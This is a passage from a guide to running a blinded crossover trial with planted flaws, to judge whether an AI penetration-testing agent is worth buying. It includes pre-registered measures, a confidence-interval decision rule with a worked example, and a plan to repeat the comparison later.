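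Each tester has two sessions of 20 working hours, one with the agent and one without. In both sessions, they use their usual scanner and AI assistant. The 20 hours include setting up the agent, supervising it and checking its reports, which takes time away from testing by hand. Everyone practises with the agent beforehand on a different system, because the team wants to measure how useful it is to people who already know how to use it.

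The targets are staging copies of two parts of the shop, the customer accounts and the portal for sellers. Somebody outside the trial plants 20 flaws in each, of similar types and severities, and marks some pages as clean controls. One or two people who won't take part try both targets first, to check that they are about equally hard. The team then assigns two testers at random to each row:

| First session | Second session |
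|---|---|
| Accounts, with the agent | Seller portal, without |
| Accounts, without | Seller portal, with the agent |
| Seller portal, with the agent | Accounts, without |
| Seller portal, without | Accounts, with the agent |

This way, neither an easier target nor practice from the first session favours one side. To balance experience, the team can assign the four most experienced testers first, one to each row, and then the other four. Every session starts from a fresh copy of the target, so nobody benefits from an earlier tester's work. All sessions take place within a few weeks, and the team asks the vendor not to change the model in that time.

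Testers don't discuss the targets until the trial is over, and they use the agent only in the sessions assigned to it. Afterwards, the team asks whether anyone broke these rules and promises not to penalize anyone who did. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest this amnesty because it lets researchers exclude the affected results.

The testers know when they are using the agent, but the people judging their reports don't need to. A colleague puts every report into the same template, removes names and times, and shuffles them. Two reviewers then judge each report independently, without knowing which session it came from. Afterwards, they guess which reports involved the agent. If they are right much more than half the time, the template didn't hide the source well enough, and the reviewers' opinions of AI may have affected their verdicts.

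Before the first session, the team writes down its measures and gives a dated copy to someone outside the trial. The main measure is the net value of a session in hours. With the values from the worked example, each confirmed finding adds 4 hours and each false report subtracts 2. The team also records critical findings, findings that only one side made, and actions outside the scope, but these don't change the main result.

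The team also writes its decision rule in the same document. Suppose the agent would cost $300 per session, as much as 3 hours of staff time. For each tester, the team takes the net value of the session with the agent and subtracts the net value of the session without it. It then calculates an 80% confidence interval for the average difference.

- If the whole interval is above 3 hours, the team buys the agent.
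- If the whole interval is below 3 hours, it doesn't.
- If the interval includes 3 hours, it runs one more round with new testers and then goes by the average.
- If the agent acts outside the scope even once, the team buys nothing until the vendor has fixed the cause.

A team that uses an 80% interval accepts a one-in-ten chance of buying an agent that only just covers its price, which is reasonable if it can cancel the contract. The limit of one extra round matters because a team that kept adding testers until the result looked good would eventually buy almost any agent.

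Suppose the eight differences are 18, 16, 12, 10, 8, 6, −2 and −4 hours. The average is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 7.9, so the interval is

8 ± 1.415 × 7.9/√8 = 8 ± 3.9, or 4.1 to 11.9 hours

where 1.415 is the value from the t-distribution for eight testers. The whole interval is above 3, so the team buys the agent, even though two of the eight did worse with it. A 95% interval would run from 1.4 to 14.6 hours and call for another round.

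A team that buys the agent should set a date to repeat the comparison. RAND's challenges went from nearly impossible to easy within months, and a new model could change the team's results both with and without the agent, since the assistant the testers already have will improve too. The team can keep a third target unused for the repeat. In the meantime, it can introduce the agent in stages to see whether the gain also appears on systems without planted flaws.
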